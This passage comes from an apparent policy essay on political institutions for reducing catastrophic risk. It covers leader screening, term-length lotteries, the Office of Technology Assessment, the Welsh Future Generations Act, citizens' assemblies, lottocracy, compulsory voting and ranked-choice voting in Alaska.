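Althaus and Baumann would use a reliable test for positions with great influence, such as heads of government, chief executives and people whose feedback helps train advanced AI systems. Companies and government departments could gradually add the test to their hiring, and it would be useful even if only a few did so. It would be harder to introduce for elected office, because no employer makes the appointment. A party could test its prospective candidates, or candidates could take the test voluntarily and publish the results,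 as some do with their tax returns. A compulsory test for US presidents would probably require a constitutional amendment, because the Constitution already sets the qualifications for the office.

### Why an accurate test would still accuse mostly innocent people

Even a good test makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 candidates have a dangerous level of these traits, and a test gives the right answer for 90% of those who have them and 90% of those who do not. The results would be:

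| | Has the traits | Does not have them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the candidate | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Test clears the candidate | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged candidates, or about 16%, have the traits. Barring everyone flagged would exclude more than five harmless people for each dangerous one and still miss two dangerous people. Most flagged candidates would be dangerous only if the test wrongly flagged fewer than about 1.8% of harmless people, instead of 10%.

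The test would still be useful, because a flagged candidate is far more likely to be dangerous than a cleared one, who has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. A flag could therefore be a reason to investigate further. A second, equally accurate test with independent errors would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous candidates flagged by the first, and about 10 of the 98 harmless ones. About 62% of those who failed both tests would be dangerous.

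Faking makes these figures worse, because the people best at it are the ones the test is meant to find. If skilled lying cut the share of dangerous candidates the first test catches from 90% to 30%, the test would flag 6 of them along with the same 98 harmless people. Fewer than 6% of those flagged would be dangerous, and the 14 dangerous candidates it missed could cite a result that cleared them. A second questionnaire would not help much, since anyone who could fool the first could probably fool the second.

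### Who would give the test

Whoever ran the test could influence who governs. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. The leaders most likely to abuse the test are those it is meant to keep out, so a government agency controlled by a president would be a poor choice to run it. A body chosen jointly by rival parties would be safer, especially if it had two laboratories score each result without knowing the candidate's name. But a party that won a large majority could change the body's membership.

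Voters might not trust the results either. Althaus and Baumann observe that people tend to see political opponents as malevolent and overlook misdeeds on their own side. Some voters may even want a ruthless leader. Without an agreed test, people judge leaders' character by their public behaviour. For example, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that Trump has many psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons. His supporters can easily dismiss this judgement because it was made from a distance. Limits on launch authority avoid this dispute, because people who disagree about the current president can still agree that no president should have unlimited authority to launch nuclear weapons.

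80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*, a guide for people choosing careers, rates the problem as potentially among the most important for the long-term future but identifies fewer good opportunities to work on it than on the organisation's top priorities. That seems fair for screening politicians, which needs a test nobody has and an administrator rival parties would trust. Both obstacles are smaller for background checks on appointed officials, because governments already carry out such checks for security clearances.

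### How long officials should serve

Longer terms might give officials more time to work on problems that take years to solve. But the classic economic theory of elections predicts that longer terms reduce effort, because politicians work harder to please voters when they face them more often. Either idea is hard to test by comparing countries, because countries with different term lengths also differ in many other ways. On a few occasions, though, legislatures have assigned term lengths by lottery.

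Dal Bó and Rossi (2008), in *Term Length and Political Performance*, studied two lotteries that set the length of legislators' terms in Argentina. When democracy returned in 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once, but the constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years. Each party divided its members from each province into two groups, and in January 1984 a public draw gave one group two-year terms and the other four-year terms. The parties divided their members without knowing which group would get the longer terms, and Dal Bó and Rossi found no significant differences between the groups in characteristics such as age or experience. A similar lottery in December 2001 gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years.

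Members with longer terms did more work during the first two years, when both groups were in office. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary of the published research, reports that lower-house members with four-year terms attended 12% more committee meetings and 3% more floor sessions than those with two-year terms. They also got about 95% more bills passed, though from a low base. On an index combining the measures, longer terms increased effort by 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate.

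Dal Bó and Rossi considered whether members with short terms did less work because they were campaigning. If so, the difference should have grown in the second year, as their election approached, but it did not consistently grow. Senators with six-year terms also did more than those with four-year terms when neither group was campaigning. The effect was larger for members in less secure seats, whose future depended more on the length of their current term. Dal Bó and Rossi concluded that legislators work harder when they expect to still be in office for the results. Argentine bills took an average of 327 days to pass after being introduced, and only a quarter of the members in the sample won re-election.

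Results from the United States are less consistent. Titiunik (2015), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, examined the state senates of Arkansas, Illinois and Texas. In these states, every seat is up for election after redistricting, and a lottery then assigns senators terms of two or four years. In Arkansas, senators with two-year terms introduced an average of 20.6 bills, compared with 30.7 for those with four-year terms. In Texas, senators with two-year terms missed 4.5% of votes in the 1993 and 1995 sessions, compared with 2.4% for those with four-year terms. In 2003, the figures were 2.9% and 1.1%. In Illinois, term length had no detectable effect on either bills introduced or votes missed.

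Titiunik also tested whether shorter terms kept senators closer to their voters. She ranked senators from liberal to conservative by their votes, ranked their districts in a similar way, and compared the two rankings. Term length made no significant difference in any state. But the senates have only 31 to 59 members each, so her study could have missed small effects. She cautions that changing every member's term might have different results from giving some members longer terms than others, because legislators respond to one another.

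None of these measures shows whether legislators paid attention to catastrophic risks. A senator with a longer term could spend the extra effort on pandemic defences or on subsidies for a local industry. Attendance and bill counts also don't reliably show whether legislators achieved anything. In Argentina, Domingo Purita introduced 123 bills and got one passed, while Jesús Rodriguez introduced a single bill and got it passed.

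Dal Bó and Rossi's explanation also suggests that longer terms would do little for prevention. Legislators with longer terms worked harder because they expected to benefit from the results, but successful prevention leaves no visible result. In the earlier example of a technology with a 0.1% annual chance of ending humanity, extending a term from four years to six raises the chance of a catastrophe during that term only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. Time to finish the work may not be enough either, since Healy and Malhotra found no electoral reward for preparedness projects completed within one term.

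Longer terms could still help with projects that take several years, such as building vaccine factories, if legislators already want to pursue them. Lengthening presidents' terms would be riskier. If a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons served six years instead of four, they would have 50% more time to misuse it, and voters would wait longer to remove an unfit leader whom screening had missed. Longer terms are safer to try with legislators, because each of them shares power with many colleagues.

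## Public bodies that make legislatures consider the long term

Longer terms give officials more time but no new reason to spend it preventing catastrophe. Another approach is to set up public bodies devoted to the long term and present their work to elected lawmakers. John and MacAskill propose four reforms of this kind: government research offices, posterity impact statements, permanent citizens' assemblies and a legislative house for future generations. They call the first three moderate and think governments could adopt them right away. They describe the fourth as radical and much more tentative.

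There are many other designs. John's *Institutions for Future Generations* (2019) lists 33, though he warned that many might prove unpromising. One design, by Bruce Tonn, is a Court of Generations made up of the US Supreme Court and a citizen from each state. It would meet at least once every five years to judge whether people today were endangering future generations, but it could not order a remedy.

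### Research offices inside government

A research office would tell lawmakers how their decisions are likely to affect the distant future. John and MacAskill suggest that professional associations, not politicians, could choose the researchers. The researchers would pick their own topics, consult outside experts, and publish regular reports on long-term trends, the expected effects of policies, and important problems that electoral politics leaves out. A law could require the legislature to read the reports and respond.

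This reform mainly addresses lack of knowledge. It could, for instance, give the health minister in the earlier example better evidence about the vaccine before they choose between a stockpile and hospital wards.

The best-known precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created under a 1972 law to study the effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it. Congressional committees requested most of its studies, but Congress did not have to act on them. The office completed about 750 studies before it closed in 1995. At its height it released around 50 reports a year, according to the American Institute of Physics article *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*.

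John and MacAskill cite a 1990 study in which 91% of congressional staff rated the office's reports useful or very useful. They also cite an analysis which found that the office's work on synthetic fuels in the 1980s helped save about $60 billion. Even if the office deserves credit for only 1% of that, the $600 million would have covered its final annual budget of $22 million for 27 years.

The office also studied nuclear weapons, a humanity-ending technology. Its 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War* described the results of attacks ranging from a strike on one city to one using much of a superpower's arsenal. According to the report, the effects that nobody could calculate were at least as important as those that analysts could. In 1993 the office published reports on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is much harder to establish whether this work made a catastrophe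 less likely than whether congressional staff found it useful.

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment after Republicans won a majority and sought to cut spending. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) left open whether the office was vital or largely duplicated studies available elsewhere. Good reviews from staff did not protect it, because the lawmakers it advised also controlled its budget.

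Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Members have asked for this several times. In December 2015, Representative Bill Foster and 14 colleagues, two of them Republicans, wrote to the Speaker of the House to request this (Ambrose, 2016, *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment*). In May 2025, 34 House Democrats backed a request for $6 million (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025).

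The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now does some of the same work. But in June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a proposal to cut the agency's funding by 49% (Duffany, 2025, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*).

John and MacAskill say Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has influenced the civil service and made the government more receptive to warnings about unlikely disasters with very large effects. However, the centre has never been through a change of government, because one party has governed Singapore since 1959.

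### Posterity impact statements

A posterity impact statement is a required report on how a proposed law would affect future people. John and MacAskill model it on the environmental impact assessments that many governments already require. Legislators would have to research and publish the long-term effects of any bill with significant consequences beyond the next two to four years. The statement would cover effects however far in the future and would not give a harm less weight just because it came later.

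The requirement would make legislators find out about long-term harms and give them a motive to avoid those harms, because opponents could use the findings against them. Embarrassment is the only penalty in the "soft" version, while the "hard" version has a formal sanction. For example, legislators might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expect a bill to cause, with the bill's expected benefits offsetting part of the cost.

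Suppose a bill would relax safety rules for companies that make DNA to order, saving them $500 million a year for ten years, or $5 billion. It would also raise the chance of a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 by 0.05 percentage points. Using the earlier estimate of $16 trillion for such a pandemic, the expected harm is $8 billion. A soft rule would require the sponsors to publish the net loss of $3 billion, and a hard rule would require someone to pay it. No legislator has that much money, so in practice the companies or the government would have to pay.

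Insurance makes less sense for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The premium would still discourage dangerous bills, but it would work as a tax on risk.

The result also depends heavily on how much the bill would raise the chance of a pandemic, which nobody can measure. If the increase were 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.05, the expected harm would be $4.8 billion and the bill would show a small net benefit. Supporters and opponents could each choose the estimate that suited them.

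The UK considered a version of this reform in the Well-being of Future Generations Bill, which Lord John Bird introduced in the House of Lords. A public body that wanted to change its policy or spending would have had to publish an assessment looking at least 25 years ahead, or explain why it did not need one. The bill never became law.

### The Welsh law after ten years

Wales already has a broader law, the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. It sets seven well-being goals and requires public bodies to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. Local boards write plans to help meet the goals, and the Auditor General checks how well public bodies apply the Act. An independent Future Generations Commissioner reviews public bodies' work and makes recommendations, but cannot overrule their decisions.

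The law has had some practical effects. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, reports that all 13 local boards are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the commissioner's 2025 report, though this is the commissioner's own account of his influence. Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* reports that a seaweed farm relied on the Act to appeal successfully against a short-term licence.

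Outside assessments are less favourable. In 2025 the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, concluded in a report for Audit Wales that the Act was not driving the intended system-wide change. His auditors found good examples, but also public bodies that had given it little or no explicit consideration.

A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the committee found that few members of the public know about the Act, public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first, and the Act gives nobody enough power to hold these bodies to account. The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a Labour member who helped to scrutinise the original bill, warned that compliance could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise".

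The committee wants the Welsh government to reform the Act before the next Senedd election in 2030. Recent changes to the Act have been much smaller. In April 2024, for instance, another law replaced "decent work" with "fair work" in one of the Act's seven goals (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2025). A new government took office in May 2026, and the commissioner, Derek Walker, planned to ask it to respond to his recommendations by 1 November.

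The commissioner's post may have lasted partly because ministers can reject his advice, and so have little reason to spend time abolishing the post. But this also means that such a post offers little protection when ministers most want to ignore the advice.

The commissioner has also concentrated on other problems. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) asked politicians to set out a vision for the next 50 years and listed seven aims, including restoring nature, cutting carbon emissions and reducing poverty. None of the aims concerns nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI, partly because the UK government, not the Welsh one, controls defence.

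### Permanent citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a body of randomly selected citizens who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. John and MacAskill propose a permanent national version, called a futures assembly, with an explicit duty to represent future generations. Its members would choose their own subjects, call on experts and advise the government in public. The government could reject the advice, but John and MacAskill think this would damage the government's reputation, because the members would resemble the population.

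The assembly mainly addresses institutional causes of short-termism. Its members would not have to win an election, please a party or raise money, and they would have time set aside for long-term problems. John and MacAskill also cite evidence that deliberation in such assemblies reduces partisan division.

They suggest 50 to 250 members, since a larger assembly represents the public better and is harder to corrupt. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 50 people has a 36% chance of including no one from that group, compared with less than 1% for a sample of 250. Members would serve full time for about two years, long enough to learn the subject but not so long that lobbyists could easily win them over.

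John and MacAskill also want to pay members well, perhaps as much as national legislators earn, so that fewer of them resign or take bribes. Paying 250 assembly members the US congressional salary of $174,000 each would cost $43.5 million a year, about twice the OTA's final budget.

No government has created an assembly of this kind, but Ireland has come close to parts of the design. Its Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, had 100 members and considered questions including abortion, population ageing and climate change. It could only make recommendations, but its work led to the referendum in which voters removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it substantially shaped the government's Climate Action Plan.

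The Irish assembly is stronger evidence that deliberation can break a political deadlock than that it makes people care about the distant future. The Irish public already knew about abortion, and politicians had an obvious reason to let others take the first step. An assembly on engineered pathogens would first have to persuade the public that the problem deserved attention. Ireland's assembly was also temporary, so no later government had to decide whether to keep it. Irish governments have since convened new assemblies on other topics, including biodiversity and drug use.

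### Replacing elections with a lottery

John and MacAskill want a randomly selected assembly to advise elected politicians. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with randomly selected ones. He defended the idea in a 2014 article, *Against Elections*, and developed it in the book *Lottocracy* (2024).

Guerrero proposes replacing the single general legislature with many smaller ones, each responsible for one area such as agriculture or health care. In the 2014 version, each has 300 members chosen by lottery from the adult population. They serve three-year terms, and 100 of them are replaced each year. Members learn about their subject from experts, consult the public, and then draft laws and vote on them. Nobody has to serve, but the pay is high enough to persuade most people to accept.

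Guerrero argues that elections make officials accountable only if voters know what those officials are doing. Otherwise, powerful interests can influence both who wins and what the winners do. Choosing members by lottery removes campaigns and donors, and gives each member a good reason to learn.

The effect could be large for the self-interested voter in the earlier example, who had no reason to study a programme worth $10,000 to her. Suppose she is one of 300 members, and each of the others is equally likely to vote for or against. Her vote then has about a 4.6% chance of being decisive, so her expected gain from voting correctly is about $460. Studying the programme is then worth her time if it is likely enough to correct her vote.

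Random selection would also let in some dangerous people. If 2% of adults had a dangerous level of the malevolent traits described earlier, a legislature of 300 would contain about six such people. Their six votes would rarely matter, but one such person in a presidency could do enormous harm. New legislatures would not in themselves change who commands nuclear weapons.

Critics object that ability matters, which is why companies do not choose engineers by lottery and armies do not choose generals that way. Randomly selected members would on average know less than people picked for their expertise, and they might follow whoever spoke most persuasively. Single-issue legislatures would also need a way to settle conflicts, for example if the one responsible for pandemics and the one responsible for schools wanted the same money.

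Guerrero can reply that elections do not select for expertise in pandemics either, and that under his proposal members would have three years to study a single field. No country has fully tested the proposal. John counts at least 120 citizens' assemblies and juries around the world, but acknowledges that governments have rarely used lotteries to fill lasting posts.

### A legislative house for future generations

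John and MacAskill's fourth reform would keep elections for the lower house of a national legislature and add an upper house devoted to future generations. Either house could propose a bill, but both would have to pass it. The upper house could therefore stop a law, a power that the other three reforms don't provide. A strong constitution would protect the basic rights of both present and future people, so that neither house could sacrifice one group to the other.

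A lottery would choose the members from citizens eligible to vote, and a second lottery might choose some from qualified experts in different fields. The house would work with an independent research institute to set measurable long-term goals, and members would have to justify their decisions by referring to those goals.

Members' pensions would also depend on their record. Several decades after they left office, officials would set the pensions according to how far the country had met the goals. Alternatively, the upper house of that later time would set them. Its members would have a reason to decide fairly, because they would know that their own successors would one day judge them. There would be an upper age limit for members, since a pension is a poor incentive for someone who does not expect to live long enough to collect it.

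Random selection removes the pressure of elections, while the pensions are meant to correct members' motives. But the pensions would work badly for humanity-ending technologies. In the earlier example of a technology with a 0.1% annual chance of ending humanity, a house that did nothing would leave humanity with a 97.0% chance of surviving the next 30 years, and a house that halved the risk would raise this to 98.5%. Either way, the officials setting the pensions would almost certainly look back on 30 years without a catastrophe, so they would have to reward something else they could observe, such as the number of laboratories that met a safety standard. Members would then have an incentive to raise that number whether or not doing so made anyone safer.

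An upper house that can block dangerous laws can also block useful ones. If the elected house passed an emergency programme to contain a new pathogen, the upper house could delay it while members argued about its long-term effects. John and MacAskill acknowledge that their proposal is speculative and would need better research institutions, and a culture more focused on the long term, than any modern country has.

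### What happened in Israel, Hungary and Finland

John and MacAskill recommend starting with moderate reforms partly because of what happened to two stronger bodies. One was the Commission for Future Generations, which Israel's parliament created in 2001. The commissioner could demand information from government bodies, comment on bills, and delay a vote by asking for time to prepare his comments. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint a successor, and it later abolished the post. Members had complained about its cost and its interference in their work.

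Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints about environmental harm and challenge decisions in court. After a change of government, a new constitutional system merged his office into a general ombudsman's office in 2012. A deputy ombudsman still represents future generations, but with weaker powers.

John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. Two cases are weak evidence for this, especially since neither commissioner could veto a law outright. The OTA had even less power, and Congress still closed it, although after 23 years. All three depended on politicians who had not created them and could easily do without them.

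Finland instead gave the job of considering the long term to serving legislators. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The committee has 17 members from different parties. In each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the future and the committee prepares parliament's response. The committee can also study other long-term issues, but it does not normally handle bills and has no veto. It has probably lasted partly because abolishing it would take committee seats away from legislators who might want to keep them.

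In 2021 the Finnish committee questioned GPT-3, an early AI language model, about sustainable development, as it would an expert witness. The committee was using AI as a source of ideas, not investigating whether it might end humanity, but the hearing is still a sign that such a committee can easily take up a new technology.

Other countries have been interested in the Finnish model. Derek Walker asked the Senedd to set up a similar committee, according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*. The *Longtermist institutional reform report* by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, lists the formation of future-focused bodies in Finland, Singapore and the UK among recent successes. But Founders Pledge is uncertain how much short-termism harms the long-term future and how far reform would change policy.

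### Whose interests the new bodies would serve

In 2020, the physicist Jess Riedel criticised John and MacAskill's proposals using public choice theory, which assumes that people in government respond to their own incentives, as people in business do. Future people cannot hire, fire or pay anyone, whereas the staff of a research office depend on a present government for their budget and on present colleagues for their careers. Riedel therefore asked what would stop groups with short-term interests from taking control. He also asked why members of a citizens' assembly would serve future people just because they were instructed to, when nobody would check the results or penalise failure.

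John replied that professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and that frequent changes of staff and leadership would make a large office harder to corrupt. He also argued that private and academic researchers face the same pressures. In his view, governments already have more expert advice than they can absorb and need a few trusted bodies to make sense of it.

This answers only part of the objection, because professional associations have interests too. An association of virologists might choose capable researchers who were reluctant to recommend limits on virology. Many members of an association of AI engineers would be paid by the companies under study. A lottery among qualified people from several fields would reduce this bias, but someone would still have to decide who was qualified, and the legislature could still cut the body's budget.

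In his reply on assemblies, John accepts that his design does little to make members care more about future people. It relies on the concern that nearly everyone already has, and removes the elections, fundraising and party conflict that make it harder to act on. He adds that most members will live for decades, far beyond the next election.

That reply is weak for effects centuries away but stronger for humanity-ending technologies. These threaten the assembly's own members, whose interests therefore largely match those of future people, so the assembly can serve future people too.

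Riedel suspects that people would use impact statements to block projects for short-term reasons, as often happens with environmental assessments. People can at least check environmental forecasts within a reasonable time, which they can't do with a forecast about the next century. John called this the trickiest of Riedel's objections. He suggested that an independent research office could write the statements instead of politicians, but remained unsure how to prevent abuse. This would make the figures harder for a bill's sponsors to manipulate, but it would also make control of the office more valuable to anyone with money at stake.

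The more power a body has, the more reason people have to capture it. In a comment on *Institutions for Future Generations*, one reader predicts that courts and bodies with vetoes would be captured, because almost any political programme can claim to serve posterity. One faction might demand an immediate halt to resource use and another as much economic growth as possible, both for the sake of future generations. A narrower mandate would make such claims easier to reject. An office that could examine only threats to human survival would have less room to take sides on religion or taxation than one with the broad mandate John and MacAskill prefer, which covers everything that matters in the long run.

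## Reforming political parties and the contests between them

A safeguard lasts only if the next party in power keeps it. A new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, and a new government in Hungary replaced the commissioner for future generations with a weaker post. Parties also largely control who has a realistic chance of winning office and what those candidates promise.

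In many countries, party leaders or paying members select the candidates. In most US states, voters choose each party's candidate in a primary election. An opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts turnout in these primaries at about 20% of eligible voters. If two parties' primaries attract equal numbers, each draws about 10%, and just over 5% of eligible voters can decide a nomination. In a district that one party always wins, that nomination also decides who represents the district, so a candidate who wants to spend more on pandemic defences has to win over these primary voters first.

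### How populism could raise existential risk

Andrew Leigh's *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021) links party politics to existential risk through populism. His argument runs as follows:

1. Preventing long-term dangers takes strong science, effective institutions, engagement with other countries, and a sense of cooperation and order.
2. Populists oppose all four. They treat experts as part of a corrupt elite, attack government agencies and the media, distrust international organisations, and gain support from division.
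3. They also direct attention to immediate grievances, which leaves less for dangers that may be decades away.
4. Populist governments therefore do less to prevent catastrophe, and may provoke one by raising tensions with other countries.
5. Some populist leaders go on to dismantle democracy, which makes them hard to remove.
6. Changes that help democracies resist populism would therefore reduce existential risk.

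The first step is plausible for prevention, but science and strong institutions also create dangers. The economist Christopher Coyne, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, objects that governments built the nuclear weapons that Leigh wants them to protect people from.

Leigh's second step is partly true by definition, since populists set the people against the elite and so will probably distrust experts. But populism doesn't by definition include hostility to other countries. Leigh writes in his Lowy Institute article that most populist leaders are right-wing and demonise the international order, but a left-wing populist could campaign for nuclear disarmament.

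Politicians who aren't populists also often neglect distant dangers. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters gave presidents no credit for disaster preparedness between 1988 and 2004, before most of the leaders Leigh worries about took office. Populism may make this neglect worse, but it cannot be the original cause.

Leigh relies on examples for the fourth step. He says the number of populist leaders in office has quintupled since 1990, and that Donald Trump made catastrophe more likely by withdrawing from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement. But nearly all Republicans in Congress opposed the Iran deal, so a more conventional Republican president might have left it too. Trump's record on COVID-19 was mixed, because his administration funded Operation Warp Speed, which helped companies produce vaccines in less than a year. Comparing what populist and other governments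 in similar countries spend on prevention would give better evidence.

The fifth step has clear historical precedents, including Hitler's rise. His party won the most seats in the German parliament in 1932, President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933, and he then used the office to destroy democracy. However, a national dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if it spreads across the world and becomes permanent, or starts a war that kills everyone.

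The last step depends on whether Leigh's reforms would weaken populism. He blames its rise on insecure jobs, complacent party elites, racial fears, rapid change and luck in close elections, and new voting rules would do little about most of these. In the Lowy Institute article he also calls for well-paid jobs in communities hit by technological change. Coyne asks what would happen if citizens wanted populist leaders, since a country could adopt all of Leigh's reforms and then elect a populist.

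### Compulsory voting and weekend polling

Leigh's four main electoral reforms are compulsory voting, weekend elections, independent redistricting and ranked-choice voting. Each is meant to make parties appeal to more of the population.

When voting is voluntary, a party's firmest supporters can threaten to stay at home. Suppose a party in a country of 100 voters is considering a more moderate platform. The change would win over three of its rival's voters, improving its margin by six votes, but eight of its own supporters would be too disappointed to vote, reducing its margin by eight. The party therefore does better by keeping its current platform. If voting were compulsory, and seven of those eight turned out and still preferred it to the rival, the more moderate platform would improve its margin by five votes.

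In *Moving toward the Median*, Oprea, Martin and Brennan (2024) develop this argument with formal models of elections. They conclude that compulsory voting can draw two main parties towards the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. They expect it to work best in countries that, like the United States, have a government able to enforce the law, middling turnout, and an electoral system based on winning individual seats.

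Compulsory voting raises turnout much more when it is enforced. Oprea and colleagues cite estimates of 7 to 10 percentage points without enforcement and 14.5 to 18.5 points with it. The penalty need not be harsh, since *Is compulsory voting a solution to low and declining turnout* reports that the type of sanction does not affect participation.

It is much less clear that compulsory voting makes parties more moderate. In *Assessing the Relationship Between Compulsory Voting and the Over-Representation of Extreme Parties*, Ankudinov (2024) tested the fear that it would lead reluctant and angry voters to support extremists. He compared countries that require voting with similar countries that do not, using data on parties in up to 87 countries between 1976 and 2019. He counted a party as extreme if it scored near the top of an index of populism or of illiberalism. Compulsory voting made no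 difference to extreme parties' share of the vote.

That result eases the fear but is disappointing for Leigh, who wants populists to lose votes. It does not refute Oprea and colleagues, because main parties could move towards the centre while extreme parties kept the same share of the vote. Malkopoulou (2020), in *Compulsory voting and right-wing populism*, argues that universal turnout can limit right-wing populist parties under certain conditions, partly because discontented voters no longer turn out at higher rates than everyone else. A research summary by the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government lists the effect on party polarisation as unanswered by existing studies.

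Compulsory voting also doesn't seem to make people learn more about politics. Dolan (2026), in *Forcing people to vote doesn’t make them more engaged citizens, study finds*, reports research in which removing the penalties for not voting sharply reduced turnout but barely changed political engagement. Rational ignorance predicts this, since a fine gives people a reason to go to the polling station but not to read about engineered pathogens first.

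Some critics object to compulsory voting itself. An article in The Spectator Australia (2026) argues that a citizen who thinks no party deserves support has a right to withhold consent. Allowing blank ballots partly answers this objection, though the citizen still has to turn up. Another article in The Spectator Australia complains that parties end up copying each other's policies. That could be a problem for preventing catastrophes, because at least one party must be willing to campaign on a danger its rivals ignore.

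Weekend polling makes voting easier for people who work during the week. It might slightly weaken voters' threat to abstain, but it gives parties little reason to change what they offer. Its main value may be in making compulsory voting fairer, since a government that fines people for not voting should not hold elections when many of them are at work.

### Who draws the districts

A party that draws electoral boundaries can often win more seats without winning more votes. For example, if 1,000 voters, half Red and half Blue, are divided into ten districts of 100, Red's mapmakers can put 90 Blue voters in each of three districts and spread the other 230 over the remaining seven, about 33 in each. Red then wins seven seats with half the vote, and none of the contests is close.

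Politicians in these safe seats have little to fear from the other party. Their main danger is a challenger in their own primary, so they have more reason to please the few people who vote in it than the district as a whole. In Australia, a politically independent commission of technical experts draws the electoral boundaries, according to *What US election officials could learn from Australia about boosting voter turnout*, an article in The Conversation.

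Independently drawn boundaries stop a party from choosing its own voters, but they don't make every seat competitive. If nearly everyone in a city supports one party, any reasonable map will give that party safe seats there. Changes to primaries or vote counting can still affect those seats.

### How a ranked-choice count works

In ranked-choice voting, each voter numbers the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has more than half of the first choices, officials eliminate the candidate in last place and count each of that candidate's ballots for the voter's next choice. They repeat this until someone has a majority of the ballots still in the count.

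Suppose 100 people vote. Ames is a polarising candidate on the right, Brook is a centrist and Cole is on the left.

| | First choices | Transfers from Cole | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Brook | 33 | 24 | 57 |
| Cole | 27 | – | Eliminated |
| No further choice | – | 2 | 2 |

Ames has the most first choices and would win an ordinary election with 40% of the vote. Under ranked-choice voting, Brook wins because most of Cole's supporters rank Brook above Ames. Parties in a ranked-choice election have a reason to seek second choices from their rivals' supporters, and so to avoid insulting them.

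The method does not always help the centrist. If six of Brook's supporters had put Cole first, the first choices would have been Ames 40, Cole 33 and Brook 27, and officials would have eliminated Brook. If 15 of Brook's ballots had then gone to Ames and 12 to Cole, Ames would have won 55 to 45. Yet Brook would have beaten Ames 60 to 40 in a two-way contest, assuming all Cole's supporters preferred Brook to Ames.

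*Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) shows that this becomes more likely as voters in general move away from the centre. Its model has one candidate from the left, one from the right and one exactly at the median voter's position. The median candidate would beat either rival in a two-way race, but in a polarised electorate often gets too few first choices to survive the first count. With the same three candidates, ranked-choice voting still elects the median candidate at least as often as ordinary voting does, since a median candidate with the most first choices wins under both rules. But the reform offers the least protection in divided countries, which is where Leigh most wants to see it adopted.

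### What happened in Alaska

Alaska has provided the best recent American test. Since 2022, all candidates for an office have run in a single open primary, and the top four have advanced to a ranked-choice general election.

The first contest, a special election for Alaska's only seat in the US House of Representatives, resembled the count that eliminates Brook. According to Reason's *Alaska Keeps Ranked Choice Voting by Razor-Thin Margin* (2024), the Democrat Mary Peltola received 40.2% of first choices, the Republican former governor Sarah Palin 31.2%, and another Republican, Nick Begich, 28.5%. Officials eliminated Begich. About half of his supporters had ranked Palin next, around 30% had chosen Peltola, and 21% had ranked nobody else, so Peltola won with 51.5%. Begich would probably have beaten either opponent alone, and he defeated Peltola in 2024. *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson,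 Foley and Ganz, 2024) treats the special election as a sign that the method may fail to elect the candidate voters most prefer.

Results for the state legislature are more encouraging. Wright, Reilly and Lublin (2025), in *Assessing Alaska's top-4 primary and ranked choice voting electoral reform*, compared contests before and after the change, including rematches between the same candidates, and surveyed candidates about their policies. More extremists stood for election under the new rules, but the winners were more likely to be centrists willing to work with the other party. Al Vanderklipp (2026) of the Sightline Institute, which supports the reform, reports that the benefits, including less pressure on moderate lawmakers, continued through the 2024 elections.

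Wright and colleagues studied only one legislature elected under the new system. Alaska also changed its primaries and general elections together, so the open primary may account for much of the effect. *Electoral Innovation and the Alaska System* (Sinclair, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) uses the 2022 elections to test whether such rules protect moderates from defeat in party primaries. Senator Lisa Murkowski, a moderate Republican whom Trump opposed, kept her seat that year. Supporters and opponents of the system agree that open primaries make it harder for hardliners to remove politicians like her, according to KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026).

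Parties have found ways to regain some control over who stands for office. Associated Press' *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries, ranked voting* (2026) describes how parties and campaigns have pressed lower-placed candidates to withdraw before the general election. In 2026 the Democrat Tom Begich left the race for governor after finishing second in the primary.

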